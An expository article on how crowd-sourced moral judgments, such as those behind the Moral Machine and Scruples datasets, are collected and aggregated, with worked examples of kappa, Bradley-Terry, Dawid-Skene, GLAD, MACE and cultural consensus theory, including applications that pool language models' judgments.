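# Combining Crowd-Sourced Ethical Judgments with Machine Learning: Consensus, Outliers and Contradictions

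## What is collected when ethical judgments are crowd-sourced?

Crowd-sourcing means giving a task to many people, usually over the internet, and combining their answers. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to gather moral judgments, such as whether it is rude to shut the door on a salesperson or whom a driverless car should save in a crash. They use the answers to train or test software that has to predict what people find acceptable, or act on it. The method appeals to them partly because philosophers have not settled on a moral theory that a programmer could write down as rules. Machine learning starts from examples instead, and a computer adjusts the parameters of a model until its outputs fit them.

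The people who supply the judgments (contributors) often disagree about the case, action or statement they judge (the item). Reaching one answer therefore requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines their judgments into one collective output. That output can be a score or a trained model, but it is often a consensus label, the single answer that the rule assigns to an item whether or not all contributors agree with it.

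### Forms of data

The simplest judgment to collect is a label, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". It records whether a contributor considers an item wrong, but not how wrong. A graded rating, say from 1 for "fine" to 5 for "terrible", also records the degree, but two people with the same view may use the scale differently. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that finer scales increase variability compared with two-way labels.

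Asking contributors to pick the better or worse of two options avoids the need for a rating scale, but it doesn't show whether they find both options acceptable or both appalling.

Free-text reasons carry the most information but take the most work to use. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 51,776 judgments, each a verdict with a written reason, on 1,618 real dilemmas. To compare the reasons, they used a language model to extract the values that people and language models mentioned, which produced 3,783 different expressions. They grouped these with software, and five people revised the groups into a final list of 60 values. Such data can show that two contributors reached the same verdict for different reasons, but the values recorded depend on how other people and models interpreted what the contributors wrote.

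### The Moral Machine and Scruples

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest collection of choices. Its website, launched in June 2016, shows a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident. The car can stay on course and kill one group of one to five characters, or swerve and kill another. Visitors click on the outcome they find preferable. The 20 possible characters include a baby in a stroller, doctors, a criminal, a homeless person and a dog.

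The site presents dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is entirely random, and the site draws the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. It also varies whether one group is inside the car, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and who survives if the car does nothing. The published analysis covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of people who made them at over 2.3 million.

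These people selected themselves by visiting a website that had gone viral, and only 492,921 of them filled in the optional survey on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues point out that the differences between countries match known cultural groupings, which is evidence in the data's favor, but they tell policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

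The answer format also affects the results. A visitor who thinks that a car should ignore age has no option to say so, and can at best follow a rule such as always staying on course. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format made people appear to want lives treated unequally. When they revised it, people mostly wanted equal treatment.

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) presents a dataset whose labels come from a Reddit forum where users tell a story from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Others reply with one of five abbreviations, which mean that the storyteller, the other person, everyone or no one is to blame, or that more information is needed. The researchers took posts from November 2018 to April 2019, removed deleted and very short ones, and used pattern-matching rules to extract a verdict from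 each direct reply. This gave 626,714 judgments on 32,766 anecdotes, with a median of eight per anecdote. In the portion set aside for development, 54.4% of judgments blamed the other person, 29.8% blamed the storyteller, and 2.1% asked for more information.

Scruples also contains about 10,000 pairs of short action descriptions. For each pair, five workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five thought telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Delphi, a language model built to give moral verdicts, was later trained partly on Scruples.

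### From a sample of people to a trained model

A project that crowd-sources ethical judgments chooses whom to ask, what to show them, how to word the question and what form the answers take. It then collects the answers, discards some, trains a model on the rest and tests it. Discarding alone can change what the data are about. Russo and colleagues drew on the same forum as Lourie and colleagues but kept only replies that blamed or cleared the author, so "everyone" and "no one" were no longer possible verdicts. They also had a language model reword each post and dropped every post that the model could still trace to the forum, which left about 7% of the posts.

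Aggregation can enter at three points.

Before training, the project combines the judgments on each item into one label, by majority vote or a more elaborate rule. The minority's answers never reach the model.

Contributors' judgments can be combined inside the loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the examples and which training minimizes. Let qₖ be the share of contributors who gave label k, and pₖ the probability that the model assigns to it. A common loss is cross-entropy, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, which is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the shares. If three out of five contributors call an act wrong, training on the majority label moves the model's probability for "wrong" towards 1, while training on the shares moves it towards 0.6. Training on the shares combines the judgments without a vote, because every contributor's answer affects the same parameters.

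A project can fit a separate predictor pⱼ for each contributor j and combine the predictors at the end, as researchers did when they averaged models of individual Moral Machine visitors. Training minimises the sum of ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ)) over all the answers collected, where xᵢ is the item, yᵢⱼ is contributor j's answer and ℓ is the loss on a single answer. This method keeps contributors' judgments separate for longest, but it is hard to do well for contributors who have judged only a few items.

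Lourie and colleagues compared the first two approaches on their anecdotes. With RoBERTa, a language model of the time, training on shares instead of majority labels lowered the cross-entropy from 1.043 to 1.027. They estimated the lowest achievable value at about 0.735. Keeping the minority's answers helped, but the gain was small compared with the remaining gap, which the researchers attributed largely to the difficulty of following complicated stories.

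### Why contributors disagree

A three-to-two split can come about in at least four ways, and the remedy for one can do harm in the case of another.

Contributors may disagree because the item is ambiguous. If a story omits whether the salesperson had ignored a "no callers" sign, contributors will make different assumptions, and might agree once told. Recruiting more contributors would measure their disagreement more precisely without resolving it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes unclear instructions, which need rewriting, from items that lack necessary information, which need repair or removal. The paper draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten members of labelling teams.

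Contributors give careless answers when they click at random, always press the same button or use a program to answer, without engaging with the item. Better wording does not help because they do not read it, so the usual remedy is to remove or discount their answers.

Even attentive people may answer the same question differently from one week to the next, which is called response instability. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language-labelling tasks. Removing people who give inconsistent answers would penalise them for hesitating over hard cases. The remedy is to repeat the question and treat each person's view as a tendency, as some studies of kidney allocation have done by giving the same people the same choice several times.

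Systematic disagreement recurs in a pattern because people or groups hold different views, so there is no mistake to correct. Deleting the dissenters' answers makes the data look cleaner but the record of opinion less accurate. For labels that depend on personal values, Harvey and colleagues list clearer instructions and a refined set of categories as possible solutions. These can raise agreement, but on moral questions they may do so by telling contributors which values to apply, and the answers then measure how well people follow a guideline. Researchers who want to know what people think have to keep the disagreement in the data, report groups separately or openly decide between the views.

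Confusing these causes also harms contributors. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, even though disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a faulty task.

Asking contributors the same question again helps to distinguish the causes of disagreement. If they contradict each other but each repeats their own answer, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be unclear or the answers careless. The test is imperfect, since someone who presses "acceptable" every time would still be consistent. It is also very rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. Neither moral dataset allows this check. A Moral Machine visitor is extremely unlikely to see the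 same dilemma twice, and Scruples counts replies to a post without asking anyone again.

### Kappa and entropy

The plainest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two contributors give the same label. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both people kept their own overall rates for each label but assigned the labels independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two people judge 100 acts. They agree that 40 are wrong and 30 are acceptable, so pₒ = 0.70. The first person calls 60 acts wrong and the second calls 50 wrong, so pₑ = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = 0.20/0.50 = 0.40.

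The correction can be large when most acts get the same label. If both call 85 acts acceptable and 5 wrong, and disagree on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those wrong, they agree 90% of the time. But pₑ is now 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of contributors per item. It uses the same formula, with pₒ as the average share of pairs of contributors who agree on an item, and pₑ as the sum of the squared overall label shares. Label entropy describes a single item instead: H = −Σₖ qₖ log₂ qₖ. It is 0 when everyone gives the same label and, with two labels, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at an even split. Take five contributors and four items:

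| Item | Wrong : acceptable | Pairs that agree | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 : 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 : 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.72 |
| C | 3 : 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.97 |
| D | 0 : 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The average pair agreement is 0.75. "Wrong" received 12 of the 20 votes, so pₑ = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.23/0.48, or about 0.48.

With few contributors, an entropy of zero is weak evidence that a question is settled. If a fifth of the population dissents, five independent contributors will be unanimous about one time in three. In the Scruples story of the door shut on the salesperson, the salesperson was blamed in all seven recorded verdicts. Even if a fifth of the forum dissented, that would happen about one time in five.

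Kappa also depends on what the contributors have to judge. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three people label 100 everyday dilemmas. Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for which option was better for the person described and 0.71 for whether that person played a good, bad or neutral role. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first question had two possible answers and the second had three, but one would expect agreement to drop when a question calls for more evaluation.

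Neither statistic shows why contributors disagree. Xu and Jurgens object that agreement coefficients do not distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable contributors. Harvey and colleagues add that high agreement does not make labels valid, because people can misread an instruction in the same way.

### Scores from pairwise choices

For choices between two options, a standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score s and turns the difference between scores into a probability:

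P(a chosen over b) = exp(s(a)) / [exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))]

In the linear version, an option's score is a weighted sum of its features, s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The fitted model is called a preference model, and it scores options and predicts further choices.

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.5 for each life saved and a further 0.7 if that life is a child's. Saving three adults then scores 1.5, while saving one adult and one child scores 1.7. The model predicts that contributors save the three adults with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2)), or about 45%. Under these weights, one child counts for as much as 2.4 adults. A linear score applies that ratio regardless of who was crossing illegally, unless the modeller adds a feature for the combination of age and illegal crossing.

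The 45% could describe one person who chooses the three adults in 45 of 100 repetitions, or a group in which 45 of every 100 people always choose them and the other 55 never do. If the analyst pools the choices without recording who made them, the fitted weights are the same in both cases.

Awad and colleagues summarised their data with a different statistic, the difference between the probabilities of sparing characters with and without a given attribute. For young versus old characters, it was 0.49. Since one of the two groups survives in each dilemma, the young were saved about three times in four. This could happen if about a quarter of visitors always saved the old, or if every visitor saved them about a quarter of the time.

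### What people judge and what is right

A count of verdicts describes what the contributors judge to be wrong. What is in fact wrong is a normative question, which requires an argument that the count does not supply. Lourie and colleagues treat Scruples as descriptive and warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age. Visitors to the Moral Machine website strongly favoured sparing the young. These results do not contradict each other, because the website recorded what its visitors preferred, while the commission decided what should be allowed.

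The Moral Machine team has separated what people prefer from what is right more sharply in some writings than in others. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team rejects the idea that "what is popular is always right" and suggests that policymakers might use public preferences to inform decisions, or as a tiebreaker when experts cannot agree. Using them as a tiebreaker already gives them some authority. The 2018 paper had gone further, looking forward to a community deciding what it believes to be right and then ensuring that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

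Even the descriptive answer depends on whom the analyst counts and how much weight each person gets, which is why Xu and Jurgens call pooling a normative choice and not a purely technical one. Among the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. Weighting respondents equally gives the largest national sample more than 4,000 times the weight of the smallest. Weighting countries equally removes that imbalance but gives each respondent in the smallest sample more than 4,000 times the weight of a respondent in the largest.

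## How do statistical models estimate a consensus?

Majority vote assigns each item the label that most of its contributors chose. It needs only a count, and anyone can check the result. But it gives every answer the same weight and doesn't use what a contributor's other answers show about that person.

This matters when contributors differ in reliability. Suppose each item has a correct label, one contributor finds it 90% of the time, two others each find it 60% of the time, and all three err independently. The majority is then correct about 79% of the time, so a project would do better to follow the best contributor alone. By the Condorcet jury theorem, adding contributors makes the majority more reliable if each is right more than half the time and errs independently, but most crowd-sourced items get only a handful of answers. With so few answers, ties can occur, and a few careless people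 who always press the first button can form a majority.

Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to estimate how reliable each contributor is from the answers alone, without an answer key.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with errors in patients' records where nobody knew the true entry. Their model is still in use: Toloka's *DawidSkene* is a ready-made version from a data-labelling company. It makes three suppositions:

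- Each item i has a hidden correct label zᵢ. Before anyone answers, the probability that this label is k is πₖ.
- Each contributor j has an error table eⱼ. The entry eⱼ[k, l] is the probability that j answers l when the correct label is k.
- Once the correct label is fixed, contributors answer independently of one another.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label from the answers yᵢⱼ:

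P(zᵢ = k | answers) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ eⱼ[k, yᵢⱼ]

Suppose that an act is equally likely to be "wrong" or "acceptable" before anyone answers. One contributor with an accuracy of 0.9 answers "wrong", and two with an accuracy of 0.6 answer "acceptable". The first contributor is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely to answer "wrong" if the act is wrong as if it is acceptable. Each of the other two is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to answer "acceptable" if the act is acceptable as if it is wrong. The odds in favour of "wrong" are therefore 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.8, even though two of the three contributors answered "acceptable".

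Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the rule becomes a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) sets out. In the example, the more accurate contributor's vote has a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, and each of the other votes has a weight of ln 1.5, or about 0.4. It would take six people with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote one with an accuracy of 0.9.

An error table can also describe a contributor who leans one way. Suppose a lenient person calls 60% of wrong acts "wrong", but only 5% of acceptable ones. When this person answers "wrong", the odds that the act is wrong are multiplied by 0.60/0.05 = 12. The answer "acceptable" divides those odds by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, whereas a majority vote would count both answers equally.

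### Estimating labels and error rates together

In practice nobody knows the error tables. With the correct labels one could work out the tables by counting mistakes, and with the tables one could work out the labels by Bayes' rule, but the analyst has neither. Dawid and Skene's solution is expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess, often the majority labels, and alternates between two steps:

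1. **Estimate the labels.** Apply Bayes' rule with the current error tables, which gives each item a probability pᵢ(k) for each label k.
2. **Estimate the error tables.** Count each contributor's answers against those probabilities. The new eⱼ[k, l] is the sum of pᵢ(k) over the items that j labelled l, divided by the sum of pᵢ(k) over all the items that j labelled. The πₖ are the averages of pᵢ(k).

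The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Take three contributors, A, B and C, who judge ten acts as wrong or acceptable:

| Number of acts | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|
| 4 | All three agree |
| 4 | A and B agree, C differs |
| 1 | A and C agree, B differs |
| 1 | B and C agree, A differs |

This example gives each person a single accuracy and assumes even prior odds. A and B each match the majority label on 9 of the 10 acts and C matches it on 6, so their initial accuracies are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. On the two acts where A and B disagree, their votes cancel out, and the label C supports is only 60% probable. Recounting with these probabilities lowers C's accuracy to 0.52, and the next round lowers it to 0.51. It settles at 0.5, no better than a coin toss, so C, who decided two of the ten majority votes, no longer has any influence. The accuracies of A and B settle at about 0.89.

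The calculation relied only on who agreed with whom. The model would have fitted the answers equally well if the analyst had reversed all ten labels and given A and B an accuracy of 0.11. Researchers rule out this reversed solution by building into the starting guess or the prior the assumption that most contributors do better than chance.

When Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure", nobody knew whether the procedure would converge or whether the answers determined a unique solution, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). Later researchers provided guarantees for special cases, such as when there are two labels and every contributor judges every item.

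Two contributors are too few to estimate the model without outside information. With two possible labels, their answers can combine in four ways, which gives three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (one for the prior and two for each error table). *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from just two language models on software code. It set the starting values using 400 human labels, and it gave the model a prior that favoured correct answers over errors.

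The method also needs contributors who have judged many of the same cases. The Moral Machine collected fewer than two decisions per possible dilemma, so hardly any two visitors judged enough of the same cases for their agreement to be informative.

### GLAD and MACE

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same correct label as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each item in a model called GLAD. The probability that contributor i labels item j correctly is

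P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ))

where αᵢ is the contributor's ability and 1/βⱼ is the item's difficulty. A person with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 60% of the time on a harder one with β = 0.2. A mistake on a hard item therefore costs a contributor less in estimated ability than a mistake on an easy one.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images and bad ones on 54%, while everyone was right on the easy ones. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but it must have been the reverse, since a majority vote among 48 people who are each right 95% of the time would almost never be wrong. The simulation therefore shows GLAD's advantage only for a crowd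 in which nearly everyone was close to guessing on the hard images.

The gain on real data was smaller. Twenty workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed enjoyment or were merely social. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 125 photographs, while the majority vote matched the experts on 115. Labeling every smile social would have matched the experts on 102.

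GLAD can estimate a negative ability for a labeller. When Whitehill and colleagues added simulated labellers who tended to give the opposite of the true label, the method reversed their answers and used them as evidence. Reversing answers makes sense for someone who has confused two buttons, but a person who sincerely rejects the majority's moral view on most items would also get a negative ability. GLAD would then count that person's "acceptable" as a vote for "wrong".

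Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, had a different problem in mind, workers who click through tasks to maximise their pay. In MACE, contributor j engages with an item with probability θⱼ and then always gives the correct label. Otherwise j answers carelessly, according to fixed habits that have nothing to do with the item. If ξⱼ[k] is the probability of giving label k when careless, then

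P(j answers correctly when the label is k) = θⱼ + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ[k]

A person's habits affect how much each of their answers counts. Suppose person j engages, and so answers correctly, 80% of the time, and otherwise presses "acceptable" nine times in ten. They are then about 5 times (0.98/0.18) as likely to answer "acceptable" when the act is acceptable as when it is wrong. They are 41 times (0.82/0.02) as likely to answer "wrong" when the act is wrong as when it is acceptable, because they almost never press "wrong" carelessly.

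Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which expert answers existed. Compared with majority vote, MACE raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.93 to 0.94 on ordering events. Both methods scored 0.99 on word meanings. MACE had a larger advantage in estimating how accurate each contributor was. In its best version, the correlation between estimated θ and contributors' actual accuracy was 0.90 or 0.91 on all three tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement with other contributors.

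Accuracy rose further when MACE labelled only the items it could label most confidently. For example, accuracy on the order of events rose from 0.94 to 0.97 when MACE left out a tenth of the items. On moral data, the same setting would tend to leave out the items people disagree about most.

MACE keeps unreliable contributors in the data but gives them less weight, although some projects have since used its estimates to remove people. To keep the model simple, it assumes that people are always right when they try. The MACE paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic. The assumption has a severe effect on moral data, because the model has to treat every answer that differs from the correct label as careless.

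### Cultural consensus theory

The meaning of "correct" for a moral judgment is still open. Anthropologists studying other people's customs faced a similar question and took "correct" to mean whatever the culture holds. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) imagined an ethnographer who knows neither the answers to a set of questions nor which interviewees know them. Their cultural consensus theory estimates both from the pattern of agreement between interviewees.

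Romney and colleagues illustrate the idea with tennis. If tennis players and other people take a test on the game, the players will agree with each other more, because they know the answers and the others are guessing. The theory uses this reasoning in reverse, so that people's knowledge can be inferred from how much they agree.

Let Dᵢ be the probability that person i knows the answer to a question, and L the number of possible answers. Someone who doesn't know the answer picks each option with equal probability, so the probability of a correct answer is Dᵢ + (1 − Dᵢ)/L. A person with Dᵢ = 0.7 therefore has a 76% chance of answering a five-option question correctly. Romney and colleagues call Dᵢ "competence", which, unlike accuracy, excludes lucky guesses.

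Two people who both know an answer will match. If either of them is guessing, they match with probability 1/L. The probability mᵢⱼ that persons i and j give the same answer is therefore

mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

and rearranging gives

DᵢDⱼ = (L × mᵢⱼ − 1)/(L − 1)

The ethnographer can observe everything on the right-hand side. Suppose three people answer true-or-false questions (L = 2). A and B give the same answer 86% of the time, A and C 72.5%, and B and C 70%. The products of each pair's competences are therefore 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives A's competence squared, 0.72 × 0.45/0.40 = 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. Bayes' rule then uses these competences to weight the answers and yields the most probable answer key.

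The method assumes that everyone answers from the same answer key, that people answer independently given that key, and that each person's competence is the same on every question. Under these conditions, a few people are enough. Romney and colleagues report good results with as few as four in familiar domains.

James Boster's study of the Aguaruna has been cited as evidence that agreement indicates knowledge. Boster led participants through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, as one would expect if the rest were partly guessing. The inference is weaker for moral questions, because a person with firm minority views also answers consistently.

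Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, the theory includes a test of its main assumption, that everyone shares one answer key. If they do, the table of corrected agreements is the table of products DᵢDⱼ, which a single underlying factor fully explains. Analysts check this with the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each independent factor explains. By convention, a first eigenvalue at least three times as large as the second supports a single shared culture. Romney and colleagues hold that the model does not apply if some people's answers correlate negatively with others'.

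The test can miss substantial disagreement. Suppose that everyone has the same competence and answers many true-or-false questions, and that four-fifths of the people share one answer key while the rest share an unrelated one. The first eigenvalue is then four times the second, so the data pass the test. Two groups of equal size whose keys differ on a fifth of the questions also give a ratio of four. Two halves of a society could agree that theft and cruelty are wrong but disagree about every controversial item on the list, and the test could still classify them as one culture.

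### Several cultures and new items

A researcher who suspects that respondents come from several cultures has to decide how many there are. The original theory also treats the answer to each question separately, so knowing what a group thinks of lying to a friend doesn't help predict what it thinks of lying to a colleague.

Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, address both problems with a Bayesian extension for ratings on a continuous scale. It assigns each person i to one culture v. On a transformed scale without end points, the person's rating of item k is

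rating = aᵢ × (Tᵥₖ + error) + bᵢ

where Tᵥₖ is the culture's consensus on the item. The error has a standard deviation of λₖ/Eᵢ, so it grows with the item's difficulty λₖ and shrinks with the person's competence Eᵢ. The terms aᵢ and bᵢ describe how people use the scale: a high aᵢ means that someone favours the ends, and a high bᵢ that someone rates everything high.

The number of cultures comes from a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups but tends to put people into groups that already exist. To predict new items, the extension uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or an image. Each culture has its own weights ωᵥ, and its consensus on item k is the weighted sum of the numbers in the item's embedding φₖ:

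Tᵥₖ = φₖ · ωᵥ

Two items with similar embeddings therefore get similar consensus values, even if nobody has rated one of them.

Gürkan and Suchow tested this on 40 datasets of people's ratings of jokes, foods, risks, leaders and faces. None of the datasets contained moral judgments. They fitted the model to most of the items in each dataset and predicted the rest. On average, the version with several cultures accounted for 41% of the variance, and the one with a single culture for 33%. The original theory accounted for almost none because it cannot distinguish between new items. Allowing several cultures improved predictive accuracy in 32 of the 40 datasets, and a single culture did not fit best in any of them. The estimated number of cultures averaged 4.8.

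There are reasons to doubt that these are all cultures in the ordinary sense. The model found five for ratings of skin colour in photographs and five for hair colour, where differences in how people use a scale seem a likelier explanation than rival belief systems. Gürkan and Suchow's own checks point the same way. On the leadership ratings they fixed one part of the model at a time:

| Version of the model | Cultures found | Variance accounted for |
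|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6 | 35% |
| Same aᵢ for everyone | 1 | 31% |
| Same bᵢ for everyone | 2 | 25% |
| Same competence for everyone | 10 | 23% |
| Same difficulty for all items | 8 | 24% |

A modelling choice that lowered predictive power by four percentage points reduced the number of cultures from six to one. The groups did not match demographic categories either, so no evidence outside the ratings confirmed them. Gürkan and Suchow concede that people belong to several overlapping cultures, but their model assigns each person to only one.

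A related study, *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024), deals more directly with ethics. It analysed a September 2021 survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions, including how responsible it is to use AI for deepfakes, in war or to answer emergency calls. The model sorted respondents into four consensuses, held by 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One group was consistently more positive than the others and another consistently more negative. A single average would have hidden these differences, although they could reflect a general mood about technology more than distinct views on each use.

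### Language models as contributors

Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, treating each model as a contributor. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) asked ten models how someone from each of ten countries would answer 146 questions from the World Values Survey, which collects people's beliefs in dozens of countries. The questions covered twelve subjects, and the researchers worded each question six ways.

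The study fitted the theory separately to the models' answers and to people's answers, then compared the two consensuses. On ethical values and norms, the models' consensus matched the human one on 50% of questions in five countries with little ethnic diversity, and on 34% in five countries with more. The models also agreed with each other less than people did. On science and technology, they agreed with each other more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on only 48% and 36% of questions. On corruption, the match was at least 80%, though the models again agreed with each other more than people did.

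The most instructive result for anyone who pools models is the one on science and technology, where the models converged on answers that the population does not give. They may have done so because they were not independent. Five of the ten models came from the Qwen family, and each of the ten supplied six of the 60 sets of answers for each country. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

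Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high competence score means a respondent's answers are close to the majority's pattern, not that the respondent has better cultural knowledge. Their formula also uses only the size of a respondent's link to the shared factor and ignores its sign, so someone who reliably gave the opposite answers would also score as highly competent.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, pooled moral judgments from language models. They took 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Scruples also used and had a language model rewrite them in shorter, more neutral language. Several models, including that one, then scored each dilemma from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five approaches to ethics: justice, virtue, deontology (following duties and rules), utilitarianism (producing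 the greatest total benefit) and common sense.

Their method adapts Dawid and Skene's to graded scores. Each dilemma has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable. Each model has two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1, one for the scores it gives to acceptable cases and one for the scores it gives to unacceptable cases. EM alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the means and spreads of the curves. A model strongly influences the result if its two curves are narrow and far apart. GPT-4o mini's mean scores were 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones. Llama 2 13B's were 0.53 and 0.40, so its scores were a weaker guide to whether a case was acceptable.

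To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake contributor that scored every dilemma randomly as exactly 0 or 1. They measured each contributor's agreement with the consensus by F1, which reaches 100 when two sets of labels match perfectly. When the consensus was a simple average of four models and the fake, the fake agreed with it more than any real model did on all five approaches, with F1 scores between 72 and 81. GPT-4o mini's agreement on justice fell from 85 to 75. With the truncated-normal method, no real model's F1 changed by more than 0.1, and the fake scored between 42 and 56.

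The fake distorted the mean because it always gave an extreme score, while the models mostly gave scores near the middle. Whenever the four models average between 0.375 and 0.625, a fifth score of 0 pulls the overall mean below 0.5 and a fifth score of 1 pushes it above, so the fake decided every case in that range. The truncated-normal method ignored the fake because its scores had the same distribution for both kinds of case and so carried no information.

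This shows that the method can withstand noise, but the mean is easy to outperform. A median, or a majority vote on each model's verdict, would also have limited the damage, and Yuan and colleagues tested neither. A random rater is also unlike a dissenter with a coherent view. The model closest to such a dissenter was Llama 2 13B, which agreed least with the consensus on deontology and utilitarianism. The researchers called it misaligned and retrained its representation of those two words towards the consensus, which raised its agreement on deontology from 38 to 59. They take such success as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. However, a model can also learn a consistent prejudice, so the result shows only that the consensus has a learnable pattern.

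When four versions of Llama were the only contributors, agreement was low, and the weakest one agreed even less after retraining. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists". However, the procedure still produced a probability for every dilemma, and a user who looked only at those probabilities would not have known that agreement was low.

They also compared the models' consensus with people's verdicts on 400 dilemmas. The two agreed on 56% of cases for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, where chance would give 50%. On cases that people had rated totally moral or totally immoral, agreement rose to 68% for deontology and 78% for utilitarianism. In one dilemma, a man traded his nephews' Xbox for furniture after they neglected school for it. Small groups of Asian and European contributors both found this acceptable, but it was not acceptable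 according to the models' consensus.

Agreement among models can show that a verdict does not depend on one model's quirks, and it can expose a model that answers at random, but it cannot show that people share the verdict. Models learn from overlapping text and may make the same mistakes, in which case agreement from a second model adds little evidence. Yuan and colleagues accept part of this and describe their aim as "coherence over correctness".

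### What competence measures

All these models assume that each item has one correct answer, at least within a group. They also assume that contributors' errors are independent and that most contributors do better than chance. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls Dawid and Skene's model "a simplified version of reality" but says it has proved very useful. Its usefulness is easiest to establish when researchers can check its estimates against known answers, as they could with the expert labels for smiles and sentences.

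Shared errors can distort a model's estimates even when a correct answer exists. If three contributors copy from the same source, they agree on every item, including those the source got wrong. The model treats their agreement as independent confirmation and estimates that all three are highly accurate. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states a related condition, that an item affects people's answers only through its correct label. A story told from one person's side breaks this condition because it can mislead all its readers in the same direction.

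Where people hold different moral views, the models rate the larger group as more accurate because it is larger. Suppose five contributors judge 100 acts and agree on 70 of them. On the other 30, three contributors say "wrong" and two say "acceptable". Starting from the majority labels, a Dawid-Skene model with one accuracy per person estimates the three contributors' accuracy at 100%, or 99% if the analyst rules out certainty, and the other two's at 70%. If one of the three then judges another act "wrong" and both of the others judge it "acceptable", the odds for "wrong" are 99/(2.33 × 2.33), or about 18 to 1. The model therefore gives "wrong" a probability of 95%, even though two of the three people who judged the act said "acceptable".

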